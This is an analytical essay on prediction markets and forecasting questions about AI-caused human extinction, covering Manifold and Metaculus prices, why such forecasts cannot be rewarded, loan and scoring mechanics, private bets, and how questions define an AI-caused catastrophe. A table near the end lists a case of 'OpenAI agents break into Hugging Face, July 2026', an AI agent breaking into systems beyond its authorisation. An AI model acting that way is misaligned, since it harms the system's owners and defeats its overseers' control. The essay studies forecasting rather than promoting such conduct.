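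In 2025, the price on Randall's market was 5%. The prices for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all between 12% and 13%. By June 2026, Dillard's market had reached 14%, with 814 traders, a large number for Manifold. His market on the 2026 NBA champion had 266, and most of his others had fewer than 50. One listing shows a trading volume of 4.2 million mana on the 2100 market, mislabeled as dollars. At the 2023 rate of 100 mana to the dollar, that would be about $42,000, and volume counts the same mana again each time somebody buys or sells.

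Manifold's 14% is seven times the 2% on lbiii's question, the nearest equivalent on Metaculus. Much of that gap could arise because a market price behaves more like a mean than a median. In January 2025 the mean on lbiii's question was 19.1%, far above the median.

### Extinction by AI priced above extinction by anything

A user called jack opened a Manifold market on human extinction from any cause before 2030. It resolves NO if even one person is alive on 1 January 2030. Only biological humans count, so jack would resolve it YES if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers. In that case, YES bettors might be able to collect their mana.

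If AI killed everyone, humans would be extinct, so the price in jack's market should have been at least as high as the price in Randall's, but it was lower. This didn't surprise jack, who blamed the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a specific scenario more probable than the general event that includes it. Another cause, in jack's view, was that the rewards that make prediction markets accurate on most subjects work against accuracy on this one.

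In an election market, traders would quickly remove such a mismatch. Suppose extinction from any cause trades at 4% and extinction by AI at 5%. A trader could buy a YES share in the first market for 0.04 mana and a NO share in the second for 0.95. She would spend 0.99 mana, and at least one of the shares would pay 1 mana whatever happened. But the YES share pays out only if humanity is extinct, when she can't use the mana. She does better by buying only the NO share, so nobody makes the YES purchase that would raise the price in jack's market on extinction from any cause.

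Another user found a figure of 14% absurd, and jack defended it with a chain of Metaculus forecasts from the time. They gave a 50% chance of weak AGI (an early form of artificial general intelligence) by the start of 2027, a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years of that, and a 50% chance that its arrival would go badly. They also gave a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, and a 40% chance that such a loss, from any cause, would end in extinction. Multiplying the five forecasts gives 3.6%. jack thought the true figure was much higher because the steps are correlated and a hostile AI would be deadlier than other disasters.

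The chain makes a few percent look reasonable, but the result is sensitive to its inputs. If the last step is 80%, as one forecaster's figures implied for AI, the product doubles to 7.2%. If the chance of a 95% loss is 22%, the Metaculus figure of August 2025, and the other steps stay the same, the product drops to about 1%. Randall's 5% is between these two results.

### The flat price from 2060 to 2150

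If the 2025 prices are read as beliefs, they imply that the risk almost disappears after 2060. The table below assumes the largest rise consistent with these prices, from 12% for 2060 to 13% for 2150. The last column shows the average yearly risk in each period if humanity has survived to the start of it.

| Period | Chance that AI wipes out humanity in it | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2030 | 5% | 1.0% |
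| 2030 to 2060 | 7% | 0.25% |
| 2060 to 2150 | 1% | 0.013% |

The yearly risk after 2060 is about a twentieth of what it was in the three decades before. (On a separate 2030 market that Eliezer Yudkowsky designed to be cancelled before its deadline, the price in 2025 was 13%, which would leave no risk at all for the following 120 years.)

Someone could sincerely believe this if she expects humanity to build a superintelligent AI within a few decades and thinks people will lose control of it either at once or never. Little of the risk would then remain after 2060. Metaculus forecasters seem to hold a weaker version of that view. Their forecast for the date of the last death in an AI-caused extinction had a 25th percentile of May 2033, a median of February 2046 and a 75th percentile of 2086. An earlier Metaculus forecast, with slightly fewer forecasters, had a 75th percentile of 2101.

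By rough interpolation, the later set of dates puts about 60% of the risk before 2060. With those dates, a 12% probability for 2060 implies between 15% and 20% for 2150. Randall's 5% for 2030 is hard to reconcile with that range, because the dates put less than a quarter of the risk before 2030, which implies a total above 20%. Manifold's curve is therefore too steep at the start and too flat at the end to fit those dates, though the mismatch at the far end is only a few percentage points.

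The curve looks quite different when traders have to divide the probability among periods within one market. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* offers years as answers, with prices that add up to 100%. Traders put 11% on 2050 to 2075, 31% on 2075 to 2100, and 22% on "Never". These figures are poor evidence about dates, because only eight people had traded and a million deaths is a much less severe event than extinction. But traders in this market can't raise one period without lowering another, whereas traders in the separate extinction markets don't have to compare 2060 with 2150.

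The question's format may also affect the price. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* asks traders to choose among five futures described by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, with a deadline of 2150. In December 2025, the future in which AI causes "our extinction or similar" was priced at 7%, with 77 traders in the market. That was a little over half the 2025 price on the dedicated 2150 market, even though "or similar" makes the event broader. One trader linked to another market on the same five futures for anyone interested in arbitrage over 120 years.

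The line may be flat because many traders have one general estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone and apply it to any distant deadline. A trader who thinks the 2150 price should be 20% also has little reason to move it there.

### Polls weighted by mana

Several Manifold users say that these prices shouldn't be read as ordinary market prices. A market creator called scrooge mcduck wrote that the markets "trade more like opinion polls" and that their prices aren't very informative. YES holders would be dead if they won, while NO holders have to wait years or decades for a payout and could earn more mana on other markets in the meantime. This is why scrooge mcduck opened markets on smaller AI disasters, where people would still be alive to settle the markets.

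In *AI Doom Markets*, Ihor Kendiukhov listed several markets of this kind, some his own and some created by other users. In one, traders bet on how AI would kill everyone if it did, and the leading answer was a gradual monopolisation of resources, ahead of an engineered pandemic. A commenter replied that markets where traders can't benefit from a YES are in effect "mana-weighted polls", which are interesting but need careful interpretation.

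Weighting opinions by mana can make a large difference. Suppose nine people with 100 mana each think the risk is 1%, and a tenth, with 10,000 mana, thinks it is 30%. The median opinion is 1% and the ordinary mean is 3.9%. The mean weighted by mana is 27.6%, almost all of which comes from the tenth person's estimate.

Giving more weight to traders who bet more mana has some merit. Traders build up mana by being right about elections, product launches and so on, so a large balance is some evidence of good judgement. But people can also buy mana, and a skilled trader who wants a return has better uses for it than a market that closes in 2100. Those who bet large sums may be the ones who care most about the subject, in which case the weights reflect strength of feeling as much as skill.

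Some YES buyers hope to profit. When a user on the Aaronson market asked why anyone would bet YES, another answered that a buyer might expect the perceived probability to rise. The buyer could then sell at a higher price, long before 2150. Such a trader is forecasting what other Manifold users will think in a year or two, and could profit from a rise in alarm even if it turned out to be unjustified.

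### Who trades, and how little

Many of Manifold's early users came from LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky founded, where people have debated AI extinction for years. Yudkowsky commented on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which had seven traders and a price of 5%, that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everyone. He thought this left the market to settle only the narrower and unlikely-seeming case of AI killing half a billion people without disrupting Manifold's payouts.

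Like the self-selected forecasters on Metaculus, a crowd with this background probably gives higher figures than the general public would. It may also know more about AI. Both effects are hard to measure from a price, and the seven-to-one gap between Manifold and Metaculus doesn't isolate them because it may also reflect the difference between a mean and a median.

Away from the main series, the markets are tiny. Kendiukhov warned that many weren't liquid, meaning that they held too little mana for anyone to trade much without moving the price. When he had just opened *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, he called its probabilities meaningless. They were hardly more meaningful by April 2026, when the market had eight traders, 446 mana of volume and a price of 24% for OpenAI. By May, it had gained one trader and 50 mana of volume, a twentieth of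 what a new user gets for free, and OpenAI's price had doubled to 48%.

In May, the prices of the 13 answers added up to 365%. They should total 100% under the first rule, which selects the organisation "most causally responsible" for the extinction, though the title allows for more than one.

Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a market on whether AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, had even less trading. It gives eight probabilities, from 4% to 66%, depending on events such as whether humanity responds adequately to an earlier AI catastrophe. Only two people had traded on it, for 230 mana in total, so the 66% reflects the views of one or two people.

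This applies less to Dillard's market, where 50 mana would barely matter among 814 traders. Its price reasonably summarizes what a few hundred Manifold users are willing to bet mana on, and it has stayed close to the 2025 level. On *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, Manifold says that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That general claim is of little help in judging Dillard's market, because a four-point error matters little for a forecast of 50% but could mean that the true probability behind a 5% forecast is 1% or 9%.

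### Creators as judges

Randall and jack can resolve their extinction markets NO on 1 January 2030 if people are still alive, but neither could resolve a market YES, because they would be dead too. When jack joked about being unable to promise a YES resolution, Randall pointed out that a NO wasn't guaranteed either, since many things could happen before 2030. jack agreed that every question depends on Manifold still existing. That is a much safer assumption for 2030 than for 2150, by which time the creators will also be dead.

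The Aaronson market resolves based on "the opinions of Manifold moderators in 2150", a date that is too late for anyone betting for profit, according to its description. The creator of Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* promises to resolve it by surveying philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences in 2100. Respondents will say what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction, or a worse fate, before 2075. The price was 38%, with 17 traders. It is a guess at the survey's result, so it isn't comparable with Dillard's 14%. When Randall asked what would happen if the creator had died by then, the creator replied that whoever was in charge of resolution should replicate the planned survey as closely as possible.

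Market creators still have discretion when deadlines are nearer. Manifold's *Will AI xrisk seem to be handled seriously by the end of 2026?* resolves by the creator's own criteria, and he confirmed to a trader that Yudkowsky's opinion wouldn't settle it. On the market about ten million deaths, someone asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus, and the creator hadn't decided. Traders there are partly betting on what one person will later consider fair, and in a market with nine traders, nobody else may have thought about it.

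### A market that paid within ten days

On 20 May 2023, a Manifold user called Quinesweeper, who knew that a statement on AI risk was on its way, opened three markets on whether another well-recognised letter or statement on the subject would appear by the end of May, June or July. Users were trading on a question that would resolve almost immediately, because the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it.

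The May market opened at 50%, and traders who had no evidence of a statement quickly bet it down to 10%. A user called Firstuserhere, who suspected there was a letter, kept buying YES. Bets of about 300 mana, worth 3 dollars, were enough to cause visible spikes. Quinesweeper began buying the next day. Another user, Hyperion, had seen the letter, the list of signatories and the release date, and told two others on 23 May. All three bet heavily on YES.

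CAIS asked Quinesweeper to delete the market because an early leak might have come before its press release was ready. He sold his shares, hid the market from public listings and asked Manifold about deleting it. Manifold replied that it had no policy of removing markets to protect confidential information. His efforts attracted more attention. The insiders then flooded the comments with copied text and jokes, which persuaded some users that the high price was a joke too.

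On 30 May the writer Katja Grace, who had signed the statement, stayed up refreshing the CAIS website so that she could bet once the text was public. At 10:06 a.m. British time, she pushed the price from 59% to 92%. CAIS announced the statement on Twitter at 10:30.

In this market, a trader with private information could buy a share for as little as 0.10 mana and receive 1 mana within ten days. Those traders' bets moved the price, and outsiders could see from the pattern of bets that something was probably coming. Even a researcher with strong evidence that AI would kill everyone in 2090 would have no comparable reason to bet on Dillard's market.

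Even with a quick payoff, the price was a poor guide for much of those ten days. Some insiders agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying cheap shares from people who knew less. One of Manifold's best forecasters was 95% sure that somebody had inside information, but he couldn't tell whether it was about May or a later month. On 29 May, the day before the statement came out, he put the chance for May at 55%. He bet NO on May and YES on June and July, partly because NO shares in the May market were much easier to buy than YES shares in the other two, and lost a sizeable amount of mana.

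## Why a correct forecast of extinction cannot be rewarded, and attempts to get round it

Nobody can collect money, mana or points for correctly predicting human extinction. This gives forecasters on Metaculus a reason to report a lower probability than they believe. On a betting site, it removes the profit from buying YES, while the decades-long wait for a payout discourages people from buying NO.

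### Points that only survivors receive

A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q normally expects a logarithmic score of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). If the event is extinction, she won't be around to receive the p ln q part. Counting only the points she might live to see, she expects

(1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression with respect to q is −(1 − p)/(1 − q), which is negative for every p below 1. A lower report therefore always scores better, and her best report is q = 0 whether she thinks the risk is 1% or 90%. The lowest she can report on Metaculus is 0.1%.

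The temptation to report a lower risk is strongest for the forecasters who are most worried. On the site's Baseline scale, a forecaster who reports a 10% risk gets 85 points if humanity survives, instead of the almost 100 she would have got by reporting 0.1%. A forecaster who reports 1% gives up only about 1.3 points. If people did this, the high forecasts would shrink the most.

A Metaculus user recommended that forecasters enter the lowest possible probability on question 578, which asks about human extinction before 2100. The user argued that they would get the most points if humanity survived, and that nobody would care about the result if it didn't. The user ended the comment with a note describing it as "pseudo humorous".

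A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that hardly anyone will collect points in 2100. They estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists, a 1% chance that a given user is alive, and about a 15% chance that a surviving user still cares. Together these give a chance of roughly one in 11,000, so the 15 points gained by hiding a belief that extinction is 10% likely are worth about a thousandth of a point today. Another participant thought the 1% survival estimate was too low, but even a tenfold increase would leave the reward negligible.

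According to the reply, the strategy might still matter somewhat on questions with nearer deadlines, and discussing it could make forecasters think that others were already using it, which would weaken the habit of honest reporting. Metaculus encourages people to report their true beliefs on questions where extinction biases the incentives. This encouragement is probably enough to prevent deliberate distortion when the deadline is 2100, but points that nobody expects to receive don't encourage careful research.

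### Why the price doesn't fall to zero

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100, and YES shares cost 0.10 mana. She would buy at those odds in an election market, but these shares pay only if she is dead, so holding them to the end is worth nothing to her. Traders who buy NO can collect if they live long enough. If they lost nothing by waiting, they would push the price of YES close to zero, however high the real risk was.

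Waiting does cost something, because a trader could use the same mana elsewhere. If YES trades at q, a NO share costs 1 − q and pays 1 after T years if humanity survives. Compared with an investment that returns 5% a year, the NO share is better only if

1/(1 − q) > 1.05^T, or q > 1 − 1.05^−T.

| Years until the deadline | Price of YES above which NO beats a 5% return |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% |
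| 10 | 38.6% |
| 73 | 97.2% |

The trader's own estimate of the risk doesn't appear in the formula. If everyone dies, she loses the NO share, but she also loses whatever she would have had in the other investment, so she compares the two only in futures with survivors. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% need the same price before NO becomes attractive. (The exception is a trader who would otherwise spend the money while she is alive. The more she fears extinction, the less willing she is to lock it up.)

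In June 2026, NO shares in Dillard's market for 2100 cost 0.86 mana, which implies a 14% probability of extinction. They return 16% in total by 2100, or about 0.2% a year. A trader who is certain that 14% is far too high has little reason to correct it unless she expects to resell soon, and one who is certain that it's far too low has no reason to correct it unless she expects to resell.

Some people may trade at a loss to make a point. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a post by a regular user, claims that a few very rich traders hold some long-term markets, often on AI extinction, at the price they want. According to the post, these traders are almost certain to lose mana and may be trying to draw attention to the risk. The post gives no trading records to support this, but holding the price would take little mana when few people have a reason to correct it.

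Delay also raises the price of ordinary long shots. The Manifold user jack, who created the market on extinction from any cause, explained why in the comments on a Manifold market about UFOs. If a market stands at 2% and resolves in two years, a trader who thinks the probability is 1% expects to gain only about 1% by buying NO, which isn't worth the wait, while a trader who thinks it is 3% expects to gain 50% by buying YES. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* gives the same explanation for a price of 3% on the return of Jesus in 2026. In those markets, people who think the price is too low can profit by buying YES, which limits how far it falls, but in an extinction market they can't.

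The ceiling on an extinction price also falls as the deadline approaches. A month before 2030, buying NO beats a 5% annual return whenever YES costs more than 0.4%. The price of Randall's market should therefore fall towards zero during 2029, even if AI becomes more dangerous that year.

### What Manifold's loans change

Manifold has tried to make long waits easier for traders by offering daily loans of their own stakes. Each day, a user gets back 1% of the mana still locked in a bet, and she repays the total when the market resolves. She has 63% of her stake back after 100 days and 97% after a year.

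On average the trader loses the use of her mana for about 100 days, a loss worth 1.3% of the stake at 5% a year. With unlimited loans of this kind, the price above which NO is worth buying would fall from 13.6% to about 1.5% for a three-year market. For a 73-year market it would fall only from 97% to about 32%, because even a small loss today compounds 35-fold by 2100.

Loans also help YES buyers. A trader who expects extinction gets nearly all her mana back within a year and repays it only if humanity survives until the market resolves. This makes it cheaper to hold YES as a statement of opinion.

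*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that interest payments would work better than loans. Its example is someone who bets 100 mana on a fair coin, waits a week for the bet to settle, and values mana 1% less for each day of delay. The bet is worth −6.8 mana to her without loans, −6.6 with them, and −0.07 if Manifold pays 1% interest a day instead. The reasoning is sound, since a loan only changes when payments happen, whereas interest compensates for the delay. But a one-week bet understates how much loans help, because Manifold lends back only 6.8 mana before the bet settles.

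In January 2026 Manifold tried both interest and loans, according to its *New financial system* (2026). It began paying 5% a year on open positions, then stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to capture the payments. It brought back free daily loans, but capped each user's total loans at their net worth and loans on any one market at 5% of it. It also introduced margin loans, which cost 0.03% a day, or about 11.6% a year, and are available only for markets that are listed, ranked and actively traded. Manifold doesn't rank questions that nobody can ever resolve, so extinction markets presumably can't get new margin loans.

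The cap on total loans brings back part of the cost of waiting, because mana borrowed against a market that closes in 2100 counts against the trader's limit for decades. One user who had borrowed about 126,000 mana, more than his net worth of 121,000, complained that he saw returns above 5% on a three-year market but had nothing left to invest. Another said he would stop trading long-term.

Changes in these rules can move a price without any news about the subject. When Manifold users discussed a swing in the UFO market, one joked that "really we're trading on whether we get to borrow fake money or not". The same could happen in Dillard's market. Its 14% price is some evidence of what Manifold users think, because many of them bet sincerely for mana they don't much need. But the price could be 14% whether traders all put the risk at 1% or all put it at 50%.

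### Cancelling the market before the deadline

Yudkowsky tried to get round the payout problem with a Manifold market that is due to be cancelled before it has to pay out. The market is on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030, and it will be cancelled in 2027 if humanity has survived until then. Before the cancellation, a trader who buys YES at 13% can sell at a profit if other people become more worried and push up the price.

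The price of Yudkowsky's market was 21% on 27 September 2023 and 13% in 2025. If the yearly risk were constant, the passage of time alone would have lowered the price to about 17% by the start of 2025. The latest indication comes from a side market on whether the price will be above 21% in the third quarter of 2026. In June 2026, its 21 traders put the chance at 12%, according to Accrue, a site that lists Manifold markets. This 12% is not the price of Yudkowsky's market and suggests only that few traders expected a return to the 2023 level.

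Accounts conflict on whether traders keep their profits when the market ends. According to the market's description, any profit or loss will show up in traders' current wealth, which suggests that they can sell and keep the profit. But under Manifold's usual rule, traders have to return such profits when a market resolves N/A, as *Market details* and *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* both confirm. The two accounts can both be true if traders have the profits until 2027 and Manifold then takes them back.

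In that case the incentive is tiny. Suppose someone buys 1,000 YES shares at 0.13 mana each and sells them at 0.21 a year before the cancellation, for a profit of 80 mana. When the market is cancelled, she returns the 80 and keeps only what she has earned with it, about 4 mana at 5% a year. A trader who guessed wrong gets her loss refunded.

Manifold users have proposed "N/A shares" that would let a market end without reversing earlier trades. The price on a Manifold market with 25 traders implied a 5% chance that the site would introduce the shares by the end of 2025.

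Letting traders keep their profits would leave a deeper problem, because the price need not depend on anything about AI. Anyone who buys a share on the last day before the cancellation is about to get her purchase price back, so she does equally well buying at 13% or at 90%. The day before, traders who want a profit must guess the last day's price, which could be anything. Traders on each earlier day must likewise guess the next day's price, all the way back to the market's opening, so any price can persist as long as everyone expects it to.

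Most people probably bet what they believe and expect others to do the same, which is why the price of Yudkowsky's market looks reasonable. In 2025 it was still more than twice the price of Randall's market, which has the same deadline. The cancellation may have raised it by removing the reward for holding NO until 2030, or Yudkowsky's market may have attracted more people who share his fears, but we can't tell which from the two prices.

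### Paying the pessimist in advance

Two people can also reverse the order of payment. The one who expects extinction gets the money first and repays it if the world survives. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 this way. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the full terms (Caplan 2017), Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

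Yudkowsky's side of the bet is a loan that he repays only if humanity survives. If he could otherwise borrow at a real interest rate r, he breaks even when

1 − p = (1 + r)^13 / 2,

where p is the chance that AI ends the world in those 13 years. At a real rate of zero he needs p to be 50%. At 2% he needs about 35%, and at 5.5% he breaks even with no risk at all. To turn the bet into a probability, one has to know what borrowing would have cost him.

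Caplan said his side was primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his $100 without betting against Yudkowsky. He would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, not just AI, because he couldn't collect either way. Like the NO buyer on Manifold, he could largely ignore the risk of extinction and still make a sensible decision.

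Readers also raised practical objections. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. Some noted that Yudkowsky might be unable to pay, and others that the two men or their heirs might not bother to settle in 2030. Another called the sums trivial relative to the bettors' incomes.

Yudkowsky warned against reading the bet as a strong statement of belief. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan had never lost a public bet. Yudkowsky said he wanted to exploit that record by having Caplan bet on the world's survival.

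In the same discussion, a reader described an earlier arrangement that was more than a loan. He had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would expect to break even if the chance of that were 1%. Yudkowsky could think the chance is lower because such an AI would almost certainly kill everyone, or because nobody will build one in time for the reader to collect, which the reader considered the main uncertainty.

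Larger loans would test people's convictions more severely. According to scrooge mcduck, the economist Tyler Cowen has argued that people who expect doom should take on debt. scrooge mcduck replied that heavy borrowing would be a bad strategy even for someone who expected powerful AI soon, because she would have to repay the debt if she were wrong. A refusal to borrow is therefore weak evidence of insincerity. Borrowing doesn't clearly show that someone expects extinction either, because people who expect AI to make everybody rich also have little reason to save. Joshua Fox argues in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that retirement savings would be useless both after extinction and in an extreme utopia.

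### Refuge tickets and near misses

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a market in tickets to survival shelters. A ticket is valuable during the disaster, so buyers don't need a payout afterwards, and a higher price would signal greater fear of disaster.

According to Fox, the idea works only if the shelter protects against the disaster in question, the ticket holder reaches it alive, and people still honour tickets. Suppose a buyer values a place in a shelter that saves her life at a million dollars. With a 1% chance of a disaster and a 10% chance that the ticket saves her if it comes, she would pay up to $1,000. If the disaster is an AI that hunts down survivors, the ticket saves nobody, so it would be worth nothing to her whether she put the risk at 1% or 50%.

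Stuart Armstrong argued in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that many disasters are survivable or unfold slowly, and that markets might outlast some of them. He was therefore less concerned about whether winners could collect than about how traders learn. Traders who overestimate a risk gradually lose money on protection they don't need, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens, and perhaps not even then. Over the years, money moves from traders who worry about the risk to those who don't, whichever group is right, so even a market that could pay its winners would come to underestimate the risk.

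Armstrong preferred markets on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war between nuclear powers, or an accident in a biotechnology laboratory. These events happen repeatedly and leave people alive, so traders lose money whether they overestimate or underestimate how likely they are.

For AI, scrooge mcduck's markets on smaller disasters do something similar. He hoped to plot their prices against the death toll and compare the curve with those for wars and plagues, where the largest events are much rarer. But estimating the chance of extinction requires extending the curve a long way, and the result depends on how steeply it falls. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a million people is 10%. If every tenfold increase in deaths halves the probability, the chance of losing all 8.2 billion people is about 0.7%. If it cuts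 the probability by only a fifth, the chance is about 4.2%.

Some people also reject the curve altogether and expect AI to cause a few deaths here and there, then kill everyone at once. scrooge mcduck doesn't find this credible and thinks its supporters have too little evidence to depart so far from the usual pattern. But if the supporters are right, a long run of years without a medium-sized disaster would not be reassuring.

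### Judging a forecast by other people's opinions

A market can also pay according to what people later believe about the risk. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* relies on a survey of experts in 2100 about the risk as of 2023. One user, Camille Perrin, objected that the experts would have enormous hindsight bias and that the poll could take place only if humanity had survived. Another user replied that people judge how dangerous the Cuban Missile Crisis was without being badly misled by its peaceful ending.

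That is a fair answer about hindsight, but it doesn't deal with survival. Suppose that in 2023 two theories were equally plausible. On one, AI is very hard to control and has an 80% chance of killing everyone, and on the other the chance is 2%. The right estimate in 2023 was the average, 41%. But the 2% theory would be true in about 83% of the futures with survivors. If experts in each of those futures have learned which theory is true and answer with its figure, their average answer is about 15%. A trader who can collect only in those futures should price the market at 15%, even though her own estimate is 41%.

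The wait until 2100 is another drawback. Fox proposes betting on how people will bet closer to the event, assuming they'll know more by then. A bet on a 2030 poll about the risk by 2100 could pay out within a few years. Traders would still lose if they were right but opinion hadn't changed by the date of the poll.

Organisers can avoid waiting for the outcome by scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters. They ask two groups for the probability of extinction and reward each member for coming close to the other group's median. They can award points as soon as both groups have answered, so neither extinction nor delay reduces the points' value. If members can't confer and expect the others to be honest and well informed, their own best estimate of the risk is a natural guess at the other group's median.

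The method fails for someone who knows that her view is unusual. Suppose she loses points in proportion to the square of the gap between her report and the other group's median, so that her best report is the median she expects. If she believes the risk is 30% but expects their median to be 2%, she scores best by reporting 2%, even if she has evidence that they lack. As with Yudkowsky's market, a figure can persist because everyone expects it to, and here anyone who departs from it loses points.

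### Do ordinary markets suffer too?

Some LessWrong users claim that the payout problem also distorts markets on events that have nothing obvious to do with extinction. A toy model shows how. A contract pays $1 if a fair die shows 4, 5 or 6, so it ought to trade at $0.50. But on a roll of 1 something terrible happens, and the bet is off. The model treats this as a refund, so a trader who pays x for the contract expects a profit of

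0.5 × 1 + (1/6) × x − x = 0.5 − (5/6)x,

which is zero at x = $0.60. Of the five rolls after which anyone settles the bet, three win. In general, the break-even price for an event E is the probability of E given that extinction X doesn't happen:

P(E given no X) = P(E) × (1 − P(X given E)) / (1 − P(X)).

The price is too high for events that make extinction less likely and too low for events that make it more likely.

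Extinction isn't literally a refund, because the trader has already paid for her share. If she would otherwise have saved the money, extinction is equivalent to a refund, since her savings would be useless too, and $0.60 is the right price. If she would otherwise have spent the money before the roll, she gives up what she would have bought, whatever the outcome, so she should pay only $0.50.

The effect on actual markets is much smaller. In one worked example, the chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2025 is 3%, but a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would disrupt chip production and cut it to 0.2%. An invasion contract that should cost 9 cents would then trade at about 9.3 cents, a difference that could easily be smaller than the gap between the best bid and the best ask.

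The disaster also has to come before the market settles. If a president pressed a button that launched every nuclear missile three weeks later, a market on whether he would press it could pay out in time for the winners to spend the money. Most long-term contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi expire within about a year, which leaves little time for extinction to happen first. Traders may also not know the direction of the effect, since a new AI safety law could be a sign of either a competent government or a frightened one.

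The distortion could be larger for disasters that most people survive, because the payout may lose much of its value. An Australian LessWrong user considered betting on nuclear war. He thought Australia's government was far more likely than most to keep functioning after such a war, so a payout would have been more useful to him than to most traders. But he hesitated to bet because most prediction markets pay in US dollars.

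## What counts as a catastrophe caused by AI

AI will probably play some part in most large disasters later this century, if only because it will help run power grids, hospitals and armed forces. Forecasters therefore need a rule for how large that part must be before a disaster counts as caused by AI. Platforms and market creators have written very different rules.

Besiroglu's Ragnarök question on AI's share of catastrophes stood at 25% in June 2026. It covers catastrophes "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". Applying "principally" requires ranking causes, so a disaster that AI made possible may not count if human malice mattered more. The term "failure-mode" in the title complicates such cases further, because an AI that does what a terrorist wants hasn't failed in the usual sense.

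In lbiii's question 27035, on whether AI will cut humanity below 5,000 people (2% in October 2025), the fall must come from events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" substantial AI involvement in the year before. AI needn't be the main cause, because several things can pass this test at once, just as an explosion may need both a gas leak and a spark.

The question grew out of the FRI study *Conditional Trees* (2024), in which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about events that would change their estimates of extinction risk. The study's definition required AI to be "a proximate cause", a legal term for a cause close enough to the harm to carry responsibility for it. The one-year window on Metaculus serves a similar purpose. A date is easier to check than closeness, but if terrorists design a virus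 with an AI's help, store it for two years and then release it, the AI's contribution may have come too early to count.

Two Metaculus questions on disasters before 2032 require a malfunction, meaning that an AI system behaves unexpectedly. They exclude harm that a human ordered and harm from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a similar question with the same thresholds as one of these, 100 deaths or $1 billion, but theirs counts an incident unless later analyses attribute it entirely to human error or malice. McCaslin rated the differences between the two questions as minor. But if a hospital ignored warnings about a faulty AI system and 100 patients died, the deaths would count under McCaslin's wording and probably not under Metaculus's.

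The Manifold user scrooge mcduck defines an AI disaster in detail. The AI must be the main cause, the deaths must come from the same source, and Manifold traders must expect most smart people to call the AI's conduct malicious, reckless or poor judgement. A disaster doesn't qualify if the AI was correctly following an authorised human's orders. Another Manifold market, on whether AI will cause a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030, counts misuse and use in war as well as the AI's own decisions.

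Kendiukhov has a Manifold market on who would be responsible for human extinction. If people use an AI as a tool to wipe out humanity, he assigns responsibility to the organisation that built it, unless the AI's role was trivial.

### The same disasters under five rules

No platform has ruled on the large disasters in this table, so the verdicts are based only on the wording of the questions. The pathogen and the two wars are assumed to kill enough people to pass every threshold.

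| Disaster | Ragnarök: AI is the principal cause | Question 27035: no disaster but for AI | Metaculus before 2032: AI malfunction | scrooge mcduck: AI is at fault | Manifold's million-death market: misuse counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release a pathogen they designed with AI help | Probably no | Yes, if they needed the AI within the past year | No | Undecided | Yes |
| An AI warning system reports a false attack and starts a nuclear war | Unclear | Yes | Yes, unless negligence was to blame | Probably yes | Probably yes |
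| Two countries fight over who controls AI | Probably no | Unclear | No | No | Probably no |
| AI slowly shrinks the population, never by 10% in five years | No | No | Probably no | Probably no | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Cause fits, far too small | Cause fits, far too small | Cause may fit, probably too small | Cause fits, too small | Cause fits, too small |

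A pathogen made with AI's help is the case that matters most for current prices, because some forecasters consider it the most likely route to mass death short of extinction. On a Manifold market about AI killing 5% of humans within three months, Yudkowsky thought this would most probably happen through somebody using a less than superintelligent AI to build a pandemic, and asked, "Would that even count?" Traders who agree on the probability of such a pandemic could still disagree about the price if they disagree about whether it counts.

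scrooge mcduck has listed what would sway him. The more the virus's infectiousness and deadliness owe to the AI, the more inclined he is to count it. An obvious blunder by the laboratory's staff, or a poor safety record there, would make him less inclined. He admits that this isn't yet a full set of rules.

Whether a catastrophe counts as caused by AI also depends on whether the system involved is AI. Boeing's MCAS, an automated flight-control system that many people blame for more than 100 deaths, apparently used no machine learning. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* excludes traditional software bugs and simple machine-learning programs, such as those for speech recognition. Under that rule, a nuclear war that began with a false alarm from a basic image classifier might not count. The question's creator does accept an unintended strike by AI-led military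 hardware and a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves.

A war over AI is harder to classify under question 27035. If one country bombs another's data centres to stop it from getting ahead, the war wouldn't have happened without AI. But AI is only the subject of the dispute, and no AI system has done anything wrong, so "substantial involvement" could be read to include or exclude the war.

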